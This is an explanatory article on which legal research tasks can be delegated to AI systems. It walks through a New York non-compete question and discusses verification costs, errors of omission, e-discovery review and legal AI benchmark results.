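# AI-assisted legal research: which tasks can be delegated and which must stay with a person

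## The steps of legal research and how AI systems carry them out

Legal research means finding the law that governs a question, checking that it is still valid, and working out how it applies to a particular set of facts. Lawyers do it before advising a client or arguing in court, and judges and their clerks do it before a ruling. Researchers once used printed case reports and their indexes, and later searchable databases. Language models, AI systems that generate text using patterns learned from very large collections of writing, now do much of the searching, reading and drafting.

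*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on questions from practising attorneys. It describes legal research as finding the controlling law, verifying that it is still valid, reconciling conflicting statutes and cases, and writing an answer that survives scrutiny. It also explains that one missed exception or outdated rule can reverse the conclusion, so a mostly correct answer may be useless to the client.

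### One question, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a software company in Rochester, New York, dismisses a sales manager because it is closing her product line. Her contract has a non-compete clause, which forbids her to work for a competitor for a year after she leaves. A rival offers her a job, and she asks a lawyer whether her old employer can enforce the clause.

The lawyer first has to frame the issue, and "dismissed" is too broad a term for that. Many courts and legislatures treat workers fired for misconduct differently from those let go without cause. It may also matter whether the clause forbids the new job or only takes away a benefit if the worker accepts it, when she signed, and whether she received severance pay. Recognizing that these facts are important takes some knowledge of the law, so lawyers usually return to the framing after a first search.

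The next step is to identify the jurisdiction, meaning whose law applies. If the manager had lived and worked in Massachusetts, the relevant law would be the Massachusetts General Court's *Massachusetts Noncompetition Agreement Act*, which makes non-competes unenforceable against employees "terminated without cause or laid off". An employer cannot avoid this rule by choosing another state's law in the contract if the employee had lived or worked in Massachusetts for at least the last 30 days of the job. In Virginia, the Code of Virginia's *Covenants not to compete prohibited; exceptions; civil penalty* lets an employer that discharges someone without cause enforce the clause only if it provides severance or another payment that it disclosed when the parties signed. The law firm Mintz (2026) adds that this condition applies only to agreements entered, amended or renewed on or after July 1,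 2026. The section in the state's online code does not give this date, so a reader who checked only the official text would miss it.

The manager worked in Rochester, so the lawyer looks for New York sources. An *authority* is a legal source that someone relies on for a proposition. Statutes, regulations and court decisions are primary authority, and commentary on them is secondary. Researchers often start with commentary because it points to the other sources. One useful commentary is a law firm's note by Hoppe (2021), *Enforceability of Non-Competes for Terminated Employees in New York*, which explains that the answer depends on where in the state the question arises. New York's mid-level appeals court, the Appellate Division, has four regional departments. The First and Second, which cover New York City and the downstate counties, hold that a non-compete is unenforceable if the employer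 dismissed the worker without cause. The Fourth, which covers Rochester, Buffalo and Syracuse, holds the opposite. The most recent case Hoppe cites for the Fourth's position is *Frank v. Metalico Rochester* (2019).

Unless the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, has settled the point, *Frank* is *controlling authority* for a trial judge in Rochester, meaning primary authority that the court deciding the question must follow. The First Department's cases are real, recent and on exactly this question, but they bind trial judges in Manhattan, not Rochester. In *Arencibia v. Silverlining, Inc* (2025), a Manhattan trial court applied them to a man whose employer had dismissed him without cause and wanted to hold him to a three-year restriction.

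Before relying on any of this, the lawyer checks that it is still good law, usually with a *citator*, a service that lists later treatment of a case or statute. For example, a footnote in Hoppe's 2021 note correctly said that the Third Department of the New York Appellate Division, around Albany, had not ruled on the question. The Third Department then ruled on it in *Davis v Marshall & Sterling, Inc* (2023), so the footnote is now out of date. The opinion, reproduced on the legal website FindLaw, adopts a federal court's view that workers "misread" the leading case when they take it to void every non-compete after a dismissal without cause.

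That leading case is *Post v. Merrill Lynch*, which Judge Wachtler (1979) wrote for the Court of Appeals, and the departments are split over how to read it. Two account executives said that Merrill Lynch had discharged them without cause. They joined a competitor within days, and fifteen months later learned that they had forfeited their pensions by competing. The court held that an employer may not take away earned pension benefits in those circumstances. That is the *holding*, the point of law the court had to decide to reach its result. Wachtler also wrote, more broadly, that an employer that dismisses someone without cause destroys the "mutuality of obligation" on which the covenant not to compete rests. Courts that treat this statement as part of the rule release the dismissed worker from any non-compete, while courts that treat it as a side remark in a pension case do not. A citator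 shows that both groups have cited *Post*, but choosing between them requires reading the opinion.

The next step is to apply the law to the facts. *Frank* establishes only that the dismissal alone does not free the manager from her non-compete. *Post* also restates New York's general test, under which a non-compete stands only as far as the employer reasonably needs it to protect legitimate interests, and only if it is not unduly harsh on the worker. The company has closed her product line, and competent lawyers could disagree about whether it still has customers or secrets there to protect. Choosing between such defensible answers is a *legal judgement*.

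The lawyer then writes the memo or brief, supporting each statement with a *pinpoint citation*, a reference to the exact page or paragraph. In *Post*, the pension holding and the wider sentence about mutuality are both on page 89 of the official report, so a checker who confirms only that page 89 contains similar language would accept either reading. Finally, someone signs or sends the document. A lawyer who files it with a court is responsible for its contents, no matter what drafted them.

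### A chatbot, a retrieval tool and a research agent on the same question

The simplest system is a chatbot with no access to sources. It generates its answer word by word from patterns stored in the model's weights, the internal numbers set during training. Asked about the Rochester manager, it would probably produce a fluent paragraph on reasonableness and perhaps name *Post*, a much-cited case, but it would not have consulted any document. It may invent a plausible case name, which is the best-known form of *hallucination*, AI output that presents something false or unsupported as fact. A subtler failure would be to present the First Department's rule, which applies in Manhattan but not in Rochester, as "New York law". And because the weights stay fixed after training, a model that finished training before Virginia changed its code would give the old rule with no sign that the law had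 changed. *LLM Agents in Law*, a survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), lists invented citations and outdated law among the reasons a language model alone is insufficient for legal work, and notes that errors from outdated law are hard to detect or trace.

*Retrieval-augmented generation* gives the model documents to work from. The provider first splits a library of cases and statutes into passages and indexes them, often by converting each passage into a list of numbers so that passages on similar subjects have similar lists. When the lawyer types a question, the software finds the passages that match it most closely and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer from them, usually with links. Liu and colleagues say the benefit is that authority moves from the model's internal parameters to sources a person can check.

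The search then becomes the weak point, because closeness of wording is a poor guide to legal force. *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a case that closely matches a query but is legally irrelevant because a later decision overruled it. To filter out such cases, the software needs to know each decision's date, court and relation to later rulings, but legal collections often have incomplete records of all three. With the Rochester question, the search could well return Wachtler's sentence on mutuality, which matches the query almost word for word, and leave out the paragraph before it, where the court limits itself to the pension plan at hand. It could also miss *Frank*. The model would then write a wrong answer with a working link to a genuine opinion, and a lawyer who clicked the link would find the sentence there.

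A *research agent* is a language model that plans its own searches, opens sources and writes an answer over many steps. Drozdov and colleagues built one with five tools for their test. Three of them search the web, search court opinions in the free database CourtListener, and fetch the text of other web pages. The agent stores what it fetches under labels it chooses, and a fourth tool answers questions from that store, so the agent can use opinions too long for the model to read at once. The fifth tool submits the final answer. On the manager's question, such an agent might find Hoppe's note, learn of the split between departments, open *Frank*, search for later decisions that cite *Post*, and find *Davis*. Each result can change the next search, which is not possible with a single round of retrieval. However, none of the five tools is a citator, so the agent's only way to check whether a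 case still holds is to look for decisions to the contrary.

Letting a system choose its own steps creates new ways for it to fail. Drozdov and colleagues traced how several models researched one question, about a Virginia haulage firm that had stopped paying the lease on two defective refrigerated trailers. Claude Opus 4.8 made 38 tool calls. It framed the issue with web and case-law searches, read the governing provisions and decisions, extracted specific passages and submitted its answer once. Its citations were all genuine, but it left out a point that the answer needed. Kimi K2.6 made 174 calls and covered every point but cited no authority. Grok 4.3 relied on web search alone and never opened the case-law database. Researching the Rochester manager's question that way could produce an answer based on a 2021 law firm note.

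Liu and colleagues describe agents that break a long job into smaller goals, reread their drafts for contradictions, or have other agents question them, much as colleagues in a law firm review each other's work. An agent cannot verify its own draft by rereading it, because *verification* requires someone or something other than the producer to compare the statement with its source. The three designs also overlap in commercial products. A chatbot with web search switched on is already a retrieval tool, and it becomes an agent if it takes enough steps.

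### What "human in the loop" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three arrangements, and they put the lawyer in very different positions.

In one arrangement, the lawyer does the research and uses AI for parts of it, such as finding the appellate decisions since 2019 or summarising *Frank*. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which grades agents by the role they leave to the user, calls this person an operator. The agent takes steps that involve subjective judgement, such as deciding which sources are more reliable, only when the user asks. The paper describes this level as well suited to high-stakes expert work, where an agent's unsupervised mistakes have serious consequences and leave it unclear who is accountable.

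In another, the AI does the whole job, and the lawyer examines the finished memo and can change or reject it before anyone relies on it. This is the strict sense of *human in the loop*, and the one used from here on.

The third arrangement is often called "human on the loop". Suppose the software company's personnel department has a tool that immediately answers managers' questions about non-competes, while a company lawyer reads a sample of the answers each week and can switch the tool off. A person is supervising the tool, but nobody checks an answer before a manager acts on it. If the lawyer is too busy to review anything, the tool's answers still go out, whereas a memo that needs the lawyer's approval would stay a draft.

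The name of a user's role can be misleading about when that person is consulted. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same scale of user roles, in which an "approver" is someone the agent consults only in specified risky situations. If the software classes the manager's question as routine, the approver never sees the answer.

### Four stages of automation

Scales like this one go back to Sheridan and Verplank, who drew up ten levels of automation for the remote control of undersea equipment. A single scale gives one grade to a whole system, which suits legal research badly because a firm may want a great deal of automation in searching and very little in advising. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting),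 and the designer can set the degree of automation separately in each. They also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For example, a lawyer who hands over the searching takes on the new job of judging a search that someone else ran.

The research steps fall into the four stages roughly as follows.

| Research step | Main stage | A choice inside it, for the Rochester manager |
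|---|---|---|
| Framing the issue | Deciding | Does closing a product line count as dismissal without cause? |
| Choosing the jurisdiction | Deciding | Does New York law govern if the contract names another state? |
| Finding sources | Acquiring | When has the search gone far enough? |
| Checking that they are good law | Acquiring, then analysing | Does *Davis* matter to a court in Rochester? |
| Reading and comparing | Analysing | How widely does *Post* reach? |
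| Applying the law to the facts | Deciding | What does the employer still have to protect? |
| Writing with citations | Acting | How firmly should the memo put its conclusion? |
| Signing or sending | Acting | Is it ready to leave the office? |

The model fits legal research imperfectly. In the model, information comes first and decisions follow, but a lawyer makes two decisions before running a search, and a mistake in either directs all the later work at the wrong law. Analysis is also hard to separate from decision. Koenecke and colleagues draw a comparable line between legal tasks, such as retrieving and summarising material, and legal judgements. They count determining which precedents control as a judgement, even though on a screen it can look like labelling a document.

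AI systems blur that border further because they tend to return the results of several stages at once. A lawyer who asks for a summary of New York law on non-competes after dismissal has asked for both acquisition and analysis. If the reply opens by stating that New York courts will not enforce them, the system has also chosen the First Department's reading of *Post* over the Fourth's, without indicating in that sentence that there was a choice. A firm that wants to automate the search but keep that choice for its lawyers therefore has to ask first for the cases on each side, with the court and date of each, and only then, if at all, ask separately for a view on which governs.

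## What makes a research task safe to delegate

Lawyers delegated research to trainees, clerks and paralegals long before they had AI. *Delegation* means giving a task to another person or system while keeping responsibility for the result, so the lawyer needs a way to tell whether the result is reliable. Whether the lawyer can tell depends on the task as well as on who performs it. It helps to ask whether the task has an agreed right answer, whether a reviewer would notice an error, whether checking the work takes less effort than doing it, and how much harm an uncaught error would do.

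The Rochester sales manager's question contains tasks at both extremes. Finding which department of the Appellate Division decided *Frank v. Metalico Rochester*, and in what year, is safe to delegate. Every lawyer would accept the same answer, anyone can catch a wrong year in a minute by opening the opinion, and such an error in a file note does little damage.

New York's appellate departments disagree about how widely *Post v. Merrill Lynch* applies. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a proposal for checking legal AI with formal logic, argues that mathematicians can prove or disprove most of the statements that interest them, whereas legal questions often have "genuinely competing interpretations". A reviewer can spot a bad argument for one reading of *Post* but cannot mark the reading itself right or wrong, as they could a date. If the manager takes the new job because of a wrong reading, a court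 may order her to leave it.

A task can have a yes-or-no answer and still fail the test of being easy to check. Suppose a lawyer asks whether a New York appellate court has ever refused to enforce a non-compete because the employer had closed that line of business. The lawyer can't tell a wrong "no" from a right one without searching again, so checking a "no" can take as much work as producing it.

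### Errors that are not on the page

That wrong "no" is an *error of omission*. Something needed is missing from the output, so checking what is there does not reveal the error. An *error of commission* is something wrong in the output, such as an invented case or a misquoted sentence, which a reader can find by comparing the output with its source.

A memo for the manager could quote five genuine First Department decisions accurately but leave out *Frank*, and so get the answer for Rochester wrong. Even a careful reviewer who reads all five decisions would find nothing to correct.

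People are also poor judges of what their own searches have missed. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) describes a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron. Skilled searchers used keywords to look for documents relevant to 51 requests in a legal dispute, and continued until they believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents. On average they had found 20%. Of the documents they retrieved, 79% were relevant, which may be why they felt they had done well. In a 2009 experiment by Dostert and Kelly, most participants thought they had found between 51% and 60% of the relevant documents, but the average was 7%.

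Those people had run the searches themselves. A lawyer who receives a finished memo has less information, because the memo rarely records the searches that nobody thought to run. To find an omission, she needs something outside the memo, such as her own knowledge of the field, a treatise that lists the leading cases, or a second search.

### The tasks that matter most are the hardest to evaluate

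*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) divides legal uses of AI into information processing, prediction, and work that needs creativity, reasoning or judgement. It considers how easy it is to tell whether a system does each of these well. Evaluation is easiest when there is a clear correct answer and the system can observe the relevant information.

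A research task is safer to delegate when it has a clear correct answer and the documents contain the information needed to reach it. Sorting requests for legal help by area of law meets both conditions, and a researcher can compare the system's labels with lawyers' labels. Drafting a court filing has no single correct answer, because reasonable lawyers would choose different strategies. A prediction of a court's decision can eventually be checked, but much of what determines the decision, including the judge's view of the arguments, may not be in the documents. Kapoor and his co-authors cite a review of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 did, and many of the others gave the model text from the final judgment, including the verdict.

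The paper concludes that people are most likely to overrate AI on the tasks that would change the profession most. Using AI to sort requests would change little, since people without law degrees can already do much of that work. Automated filings would change a great deal, but they have no answer key, so enthusiasts cite substitutes such as bar exam scores. The exam gives too much weight to knowledge of legal subjects, which language models are good at, and too little to the practical skills that are harder to test.

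Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, the system the paper considered. The paper's argument about evaluation still holds, because graders would lack an agreed reading of *Post* however good the model was. But the argument allows exceptions, including some errors of omission. The US Social Security Administration uses software that flags draft decisions for failing to address a medical claim the applicant made. The software can find these omissions because the application lists everything the decision has to cover. Legal research would be much easier to check if every question came with a list of the authorities a complete answer must discuss.

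### The verification-value paradox

Joshua Yuvaraj, who teaches law at the University of Auckland, doubts that AI saves lawyers much at all once they have checked its work. The argument of Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Generative AI has no connection to reality by which it could tell true statements from false ones, and its users cannot see how it reached an answer.
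2. Lawyers owe paramount duties of honesty and integrity, and must not mislead the court.
3. They must therefore verify whatever AI produces for them.
4. So any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to verify by hand, and the net value of AI to lawyers is often negligible.

Austin (2026), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, gives the formula version: the net value of AI equals efficiency gains minus verification costs.

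The weak point is the step from 3 to 4. The premises establish that a lawyer has to check the AI's work, but the conclusion follows only if checking takes about as long as the AI saved, which is an empirical question. Yuvaraj's newspaper commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, calls the claim a hypothesis and accepts that the technology can be useful in some contexts. Others restate the paradox in a narrower form that is easier to believe, in which it depends on the task. Ramirez (2025), writing for the Spanish bar in *The paradox of the value of verification*, says that more sophisticated work takes more effort to check, and Law Journal Newsletters (2026) calls the burden of checking light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work.

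A critique on the Canadian legal website Slaw, *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, rejects even that. It points out that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos, and that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from a blank page. Some research outputs are plainly faster to check than to produce. A lawyer may need an hour to find the right passage in a long opinion, but a minute to confirm it once given the page. A lawyer with more than three decades in practice commented under the article that the burden of verification is "as much about what will be omitted" as about what the AI includes. The commenter also noted that invented cases are slow to check, because no search will ever find them.

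Neither side has good data on whether AI saves time. A critic in Slaw objects that Yuvaraj offers no time-and-motion analysis, but supports the opposite view with little more than one practitioner study and an assumption that the first draft is of "60% quality". A commentary in the Taipei Times (2026) cites a large field study of customer support in which an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% on average. It attributes the gain partly to standardised tasks with outputs that were easy to evaluate, but legal research is seldom so uniform.

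Software can also do some of the checking. A program can confirm that a cited case exists or compare a quotation with the opinion. *Closing the Loop* goes much further, proposing that a language model suggest legal conclusions and a deterministic program, one that always gives the same result for the same input, block any that fail its test. Someone would first have to write the law as formal rules and choose an interpretation wherever lawyers dispute what a rule means.

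Slaw's critic also objects that Yuvaraj overestimates people's accuracy, since lawyers reuse citations from old briefs, rely on a publisher's summary instead of the opinion, and forget to look for later decisions. The commenter had never seen such habits in practice, and neither account gives much evidence of how common they are. The critic's point about method is still sound, because a lawyer choosing between AI and a junior colleague needs to know how many errors each would leave.

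### Comparing the costs

A fair comparison calculates the same sum for the AI and for the person:

total cost = time to produce + time to check + (chance of a missed error × harm it does)

The table shows this calculation for two tasks. All figures are illustrative and in minutes of a lawyer's time. One task is to list the court, date and outcome of 40 decisions the lawyer already has. The other is to advise the sales manager whether she can take the job, where the harm of a missed error equals 100 hours of work.

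| Illustrative figures, in minutes | List: AI | List: person | Advice: AI, citations checked | Advice: AI, citations checked and second search | Advice: person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to produce | 5 | 240 | 10 | 10 | 300 |
| Time to check | 60 | 20 | 50 | 200 | 30 |
| Chance of a missed error | 5% | 10% | 10% | 3% | 4% |
| Harm if missed | 60 | 60 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Expected cost of missed errors | 3 | 6 | 600 | 180 | 240 |
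| **Total** | **68** | **266** | **660** | **390** | **570** |

Delegating the list to AI takes far less total time, even with a much higher error rate. If the chance of a missed error were 50% instead of 5%, the total would still be only 95 minutes.

In this case, by contrast, having a person do the research is better than using an AI memo with only its citations checked. The memo saves 270 minutes of work but adds 360 minutes of expected harm. It would be the better choice if a missed error did less than 4,500 minutes (75 hours) of harm. A second search by the lawyer adds 150 minutes of work but still gives the lowest total of work and expected harm among the three options, provided it finds what the AI missed. If the chance of a missed error stayed above 6% after that search, she would do better to have a person do the research from the start.

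Yuvaraj's formula would give the AI memo with checked citations a gain of 240 minutes, which is the 290 saved in production minus the 50 spent checking. The formula omits errors that survive checking, which is reasonable only if the checking is as exhaustive as he says it must be. It also omits the person's errors and the time spent checking their work, so it can overstate or understate the gain.

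Unchecked AI errors often harm people other than the lawyer. *AI Debt* (2026) argues that users who check AI output too little leave judges, clients and colleagues to correct or reject it. A lawyer who counts only her own losses will therefore check less than she should. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) describes sanctions as the remedy: lawyers check AI-generated briefs because the penalties for not checking now outweigh the effort of checking. That incentive is strongest for invented citations, which an opponent can expose in minutes. If both sides overlook the same relevant case, the omission may never be discovered or penalized.

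### Document review, where lawyers already delegate without reading everything

Litigators have dealt with one form of the omission problem for more than a decade. In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over documents the other requests, and a large case can involve millions of emails. Reading them all was once standard. In *technology-assisted review*, also called predictive coding, lawyers label a few thousand documents as relevant or not, and software uses those labels to rank the rest. The lawyers never open most of the low-ranked documents.

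*Precision* is the share of the selected documents that are relevant, and a reviewer can measure it by reading what the software selected. *Recall* is the share of all the relevant documents that the review found. Measuring it requires an estimate of how many relevant documents were discarded, which lawyers get by reading a random sample of the discards.

Suppose a review of three million emails selects 100,000, of which 60,000 are relevant, and discards 2.9 million. The lawyers read 2,399 of the discarded emails at random and find 12 relevant ones, or 0.5%. That rate implies about 14,500 relevant emails among all those discarded, so recall is 60,000 out of 74,500, or about 81%. The sample could by chance contain unusually many or few relevant emails, so the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 70% to 89%.

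Grossman and Cormack compared this kind of review with having people read every document. They used a 2009 exercise, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, on 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron. Two teams using software handled five mock requests, and the researchers estimated how well law students and professional reviewers would have done if they had read the whole collection. The software-assisted teams averaged 76.7% recall, compared with 59.3% for manual review, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their precision was significantly higher, at 84.7% compared with 31.7%. In the software-assisted reviews, people read an average of only 1.9% of the documents.

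Most of the human misses the researchers examined were clear mistakes. For example, one reviewer rejected an email beginning "I'm in. I'll be shredding" under a request about destroying documents. However, the researchers chose two of the eleven teams because these seemed most likely to show that assisted review can match or beat exhaustive reading, and one of the two was Cormack's own. The study therefore shows that assisted review can do this, but not that any given product will.

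A court approved predictive coding in February 2012, apparently for the first time, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe & MSL Group* (Peck, 2012). Five women had sued the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary MSL for sex discrimination, and MSL had about three million documents to search. The decision was easier than its fame suggests, because the magistrate judge, Peck, had already praised predictive coding in an article and the parties agreed in principle to use it. They disagreed about how to do so. MSL wanted to review and produce only the 40,000 top-ranked documents, at an estimated cost of $200,000. Peck rejected that cutoff because nobody could yet tell how many important documents ranked below it.

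Under the protocol Peck accepted, senior lawyers would train the software over seven rounds and then read a random sample of 2,399 documents it had discarded. MSL would show the plaintiffs every document it examined in these steps, except privileged ones. The plaintiffs objected that the protocol did not specify how many relevant documents the last sample could contain before the method counted as a failure. Peck replied that it depended on the documents, since one "hot" document might mean retraining the software, while several that added nothing might not matter. The plaintiffs also argued that MSL's lawyers had to certify the production as complete. Peck answered that no lawyer using any search method could honestly do so in a case of this size, and that the rules required a proportionate effort rather than perfection.

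Three years later, Peck (2015) wrote in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A* that it was "black letter law" that courts will let a party use the method to review its own documents. He warned judges not to hold it to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review. In England, Matthews (2016) also approved the method in *Pyrrho Investments Ltd v MWB Property Ltd*, relying in part on *Da Silva Moore*, according to *For the First Time, English Court Approves Use of Predictive Coding* (2016).

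Generative AI has not clearly improved on older machine-learning software for document review. A law firm tested both on 45,004 documents from opioid litigation and reported 88% recall for the generative tool and 64% for the older one. But Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, found that junior reviewers had screened only the older tool's selections. When both tools' selections were screened, recall was 64% for the older tool and 59.5% for the generative one. When neither's were, recall was 97% and 88%. Cormack and Grossman have long championed a rival machine-learning method, but their objection to the original comparison is valid regardless.

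Their data also show that "relevant" is loosely defined even in document review. The junior reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that a subject expert accepted, and the expert rejected 61% of those the juniors accepted. A recall figure therefore always depends on who judged relevance. This is tolerable in document review because reviewers do not have to find everything and the parties can dispute the labels before a judge.

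### Why a single legal question has no recall figure

Sampling works in document review because relevant documents are fairly numerous, but a legal question may depend on one case. If *Frank* were the only controlling decision in a library of a million opinions and the search had missed it, a random sample of 2,399 discarded opinions would have about a 0.24% chance of including it. The lawyer would have to read half a million opinions to have an even chance of finding it.

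Even if she could calculate the percentage, it would mean little. A memo that finds ten of eleven relevant cases has a recall of 91%, but its answer is wrong if the missing case is *Frank*. Peck's "hot" document poses the same difficulty, but a court can order another round of review when one turns up. Document reviewers also work from a written request, while legal researchers often revise the question as they read. A decision about severance pay that seemed irrelevant in the morning may be central by the afternoon.

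Researchers can measure how often an AI system finds the controlling authority by testing it on many questions for which experts have already identified it. The result is an average for the system. If it succeeds on 95 of 100 questions, the five memos that miss the authority may read as fluently as the rest, and a lawyer with a new question cannot tell from the memo alone whether the system found the controlling authority.

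## Finding the governing law

A legal search has to find every authority that binds the deciding court and confirm that each one is still valid, whereas an ordinary web search succeeds if something useful appears near the top of the results.

Finding the governing law takes more than matching the words of the question, because deciding what to look for is often legal analysis in itself. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested commercial research tools in the spring of 2024. One question was whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a wrongful death suit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, retrieved material about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. A lawyer would have worked out before searching that the answer depended on negligence. On another question, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI presented a California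 rule about searching cars as good law and cited in support *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned it.

### Legal Research Bench

In October 2026, Drozdov and colleagues at the testing company Vals AI published a study measuring how often research agents get the whole answer right.

Fifteen practising attorneys, with an average of 15 years' experience, wrote and reviewed the 413 questions, and each question took about four hours of their time. They built the questions around new sets of facts so that a model could not answer from memory, and kept only those on which attorneys could agree. Each question has an average of 9.4 requirements, such as the central conclusion, a particular statute or a controlling case. The attorneys included a requirement only if a correct answer had to contain it.

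The main score is the *all-pass rate*, the share of answers that meet every requirement. An answer also fails if any cited link is invalid or leads to something other than the authority claimed. A secondary score gives partial credit for each requirement met, with more points for the important ones. Another AI model, GPT-5.4, graded the answers. In a trial on 341 requirements, it agreed with the majority of three attorneys 87.4% of the time, compared with 83.4% agreement among the attorneys themselves.

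The researchers tested 13 models released between February and June 2026. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, had an all-pass rate of 42.9% and an average partial credit of 85.4%. Its failed answers must therefore have earned about 74% of the available points on average, so they were mostly right and would have looked right to a reader.

Across all the models, 29.5% of answers missed at least one of the most heavily weighted requirements, which always include the central legal conclusion. Many of the other failing answers left out a specific statute or controlling authority. A further 4.3% met every requirement but failed the source check.

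The models depended heavily on search. When they had to answer in one go without tools, all-pass rates fell by 22.5 points on average. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped to 8.7%, though its partial credit fell only to 63%. Apparently, a chatbot working from memory can get much of the general law right but will rarely give a complete answer.

The Rochester manager's question belongs to the hardest group in the test, which requires the researcher to reconcile several authorities that may conflict. The 13 models averaged 20.4% on these questions and 29.9% on the rest, and every model did worse on them. These questions had slightly fewer requirements than the rest, so longer lists of requirements do not explain the gap. On the 27 questions about whether courts agree with one another, the average was 17.9%, though the margin of error is wide with so few questions. On questions about whether a rule still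 holds, the average was 28.7%, close to the overall 27.2%.

Models that searched more did not do better. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 29 tool calls per question, while Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 and passed only 15.5% of the questions. These are different models, so a longer search might still help a given model. But a lawyer should not take a long search log as a sign of a thorough search.

Newer models have improved on these scores. The live leaderboard that Drozdov and colleagues cite for their benchmark uses only the 208 questions in its private test set. On November 5, 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 116 correct answers (55.8%), three other models had 115, and Claude Opus 4.8 had 91. Of the models tied at 115, Muse Spark 1.3 Max took about five minutes and cost $0.59 per question, while Claude Fable 5.1 took 57 minutes and cost $23.06. Scores still vary widely by field of law. The best score in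 health law was 80%, but in family law, which has only 22 questions, it was 45.5%.

### How a model can be mostly right and seldom complete

A gap between 85% partial credit and a 43% all-pass rate looks suspicious, but simple multiplication produces gaps of that kind. Take a question with nine requirements and a model that meets each of them 92% of the time. If missing one requirement makes the model no more likely to miss another, the chance that it meets all nine is

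0.92⁹ ≈ 0.47

So a model that is right 92% of the time on each point gives a complete answer less than half the time. The table shows the same calculation for other accuracy rates and numbers of requirements.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | 5 requirements | 9 requirements | 13 requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 44% | 23% | 12% |
| 92% | 66% | 47% | 34% |
| 98% | 90% | 83% | 77% |

For 90% of its nine-requirement answers to be complete, a model would have to meet each requirement 98.8% of the time. The last few percentage points of accuracy on each requirement therefore matter far more to a lawyer than they appear to.

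The real results follow this pattern. Drozdov and colleagues found that the average all-pass rate fell from 41.8% on questions with six or fewer requirements to 15.2% on questions with thirteen or more. But the models' misses were not independent. If Claude Opus 4.8 had met each of nine requirements 85.4% of the time, independently, its all-pass rate would have been about 24%, but it achieved 42.9%. The comparison is rough, because partial credit gives some requirements more weight. Still, it suggests that misses are concentrated in some answers, which leaves more answers with none.

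Errors in legal reasoning can cluster because missing one case can lead to mistakes in everything that depends on it. An answer for the Rochester manager that overlooked *Frank* would probably also reach the wrong conclusion. If the question had nine equally weighted requirements, an answer with only those two errors would meet seven and score 78%.

### The study in which AI outscored lawyers

A year earlier, the same company had reached a seemingly opposite result. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025) put 200 questions on US law to ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers supplied by a US firm answered the same questions over two weeks, using any research tool except generative AI. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%.

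Law firms including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith contributed the questions and reference answers. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up half the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity 10%. ChatGPT and the specialist products were equally accurate, at about 80%, but the specialist products scored six points higher on average for their sources.

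The AI products outscored the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by 31 points on average. On the questions where the lawyers scored higher, their average lead was nine points. The lawyers did better on four of the ten question types, which Vals AI attributes to the need to understand context, carry out a complex review of several jurisdictions, or use judgement to synthesise material.

One question was whether California lets a buyer cancel a deal or claim triple damages if a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers recognized these as securities terms, found the right statute and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, in some cases because they treated it as a real estate question. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofits, the lawyers gave the general rule and a single case but left out the exceptions. They scored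 18%, while the AI products scored 80% to 100%.

The study's main weakness is who took part. Ambrogi (2025), in *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, notes that the three biggest AI legal research platforms did not participate. Thomson Reuters and vLex had let Vals AI test their products on other legal tasks that February, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took the test and then kept its results private. Because vendors with poor results could withdraw, the published scores may overstate how well AI products perform in general.

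The human score may also be too low because the lawyers, as Artificial Lawyer points out, do not seem to have had much incentive to keep searching, and no supervising partner sent their work back. The study did not allow follow-up questions, which lawyers using AI in practice ask all the time. It also left out research for court filings, where public chatbots have caused the most trouble.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

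Differences in scoring explain most of the apparent conflict. In the 2025 study, an answer that was right overall but had errors or omissions serious enough to make it unreliable earned one of the three points for accuracy. An answer that relied on a court outside the jurisdiction, or on law that a legislature had since amended, could earn two of the three points for sources. All-pass grading fails an answer if either fault leaves a requirement unmet. Partial credit is closer to the 2025 scoring, and on that measure Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.4%, higher than any overall score in the earlier study.

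The questions differed too. Some of the 2025 questions were close to lookups. Every participant scored 98% or more on one about the new thresholds in a named commodities rule, for example. Only 14 of the 200 questions involved more than one jurisdiction, and the average score on those was 14 points lower. In *Legal Research Bench*, 116 of the 413 questions required the model to reconcile authorities. The 2025 prompts also told participants where to look, for example "Search California primary law to answer this question."

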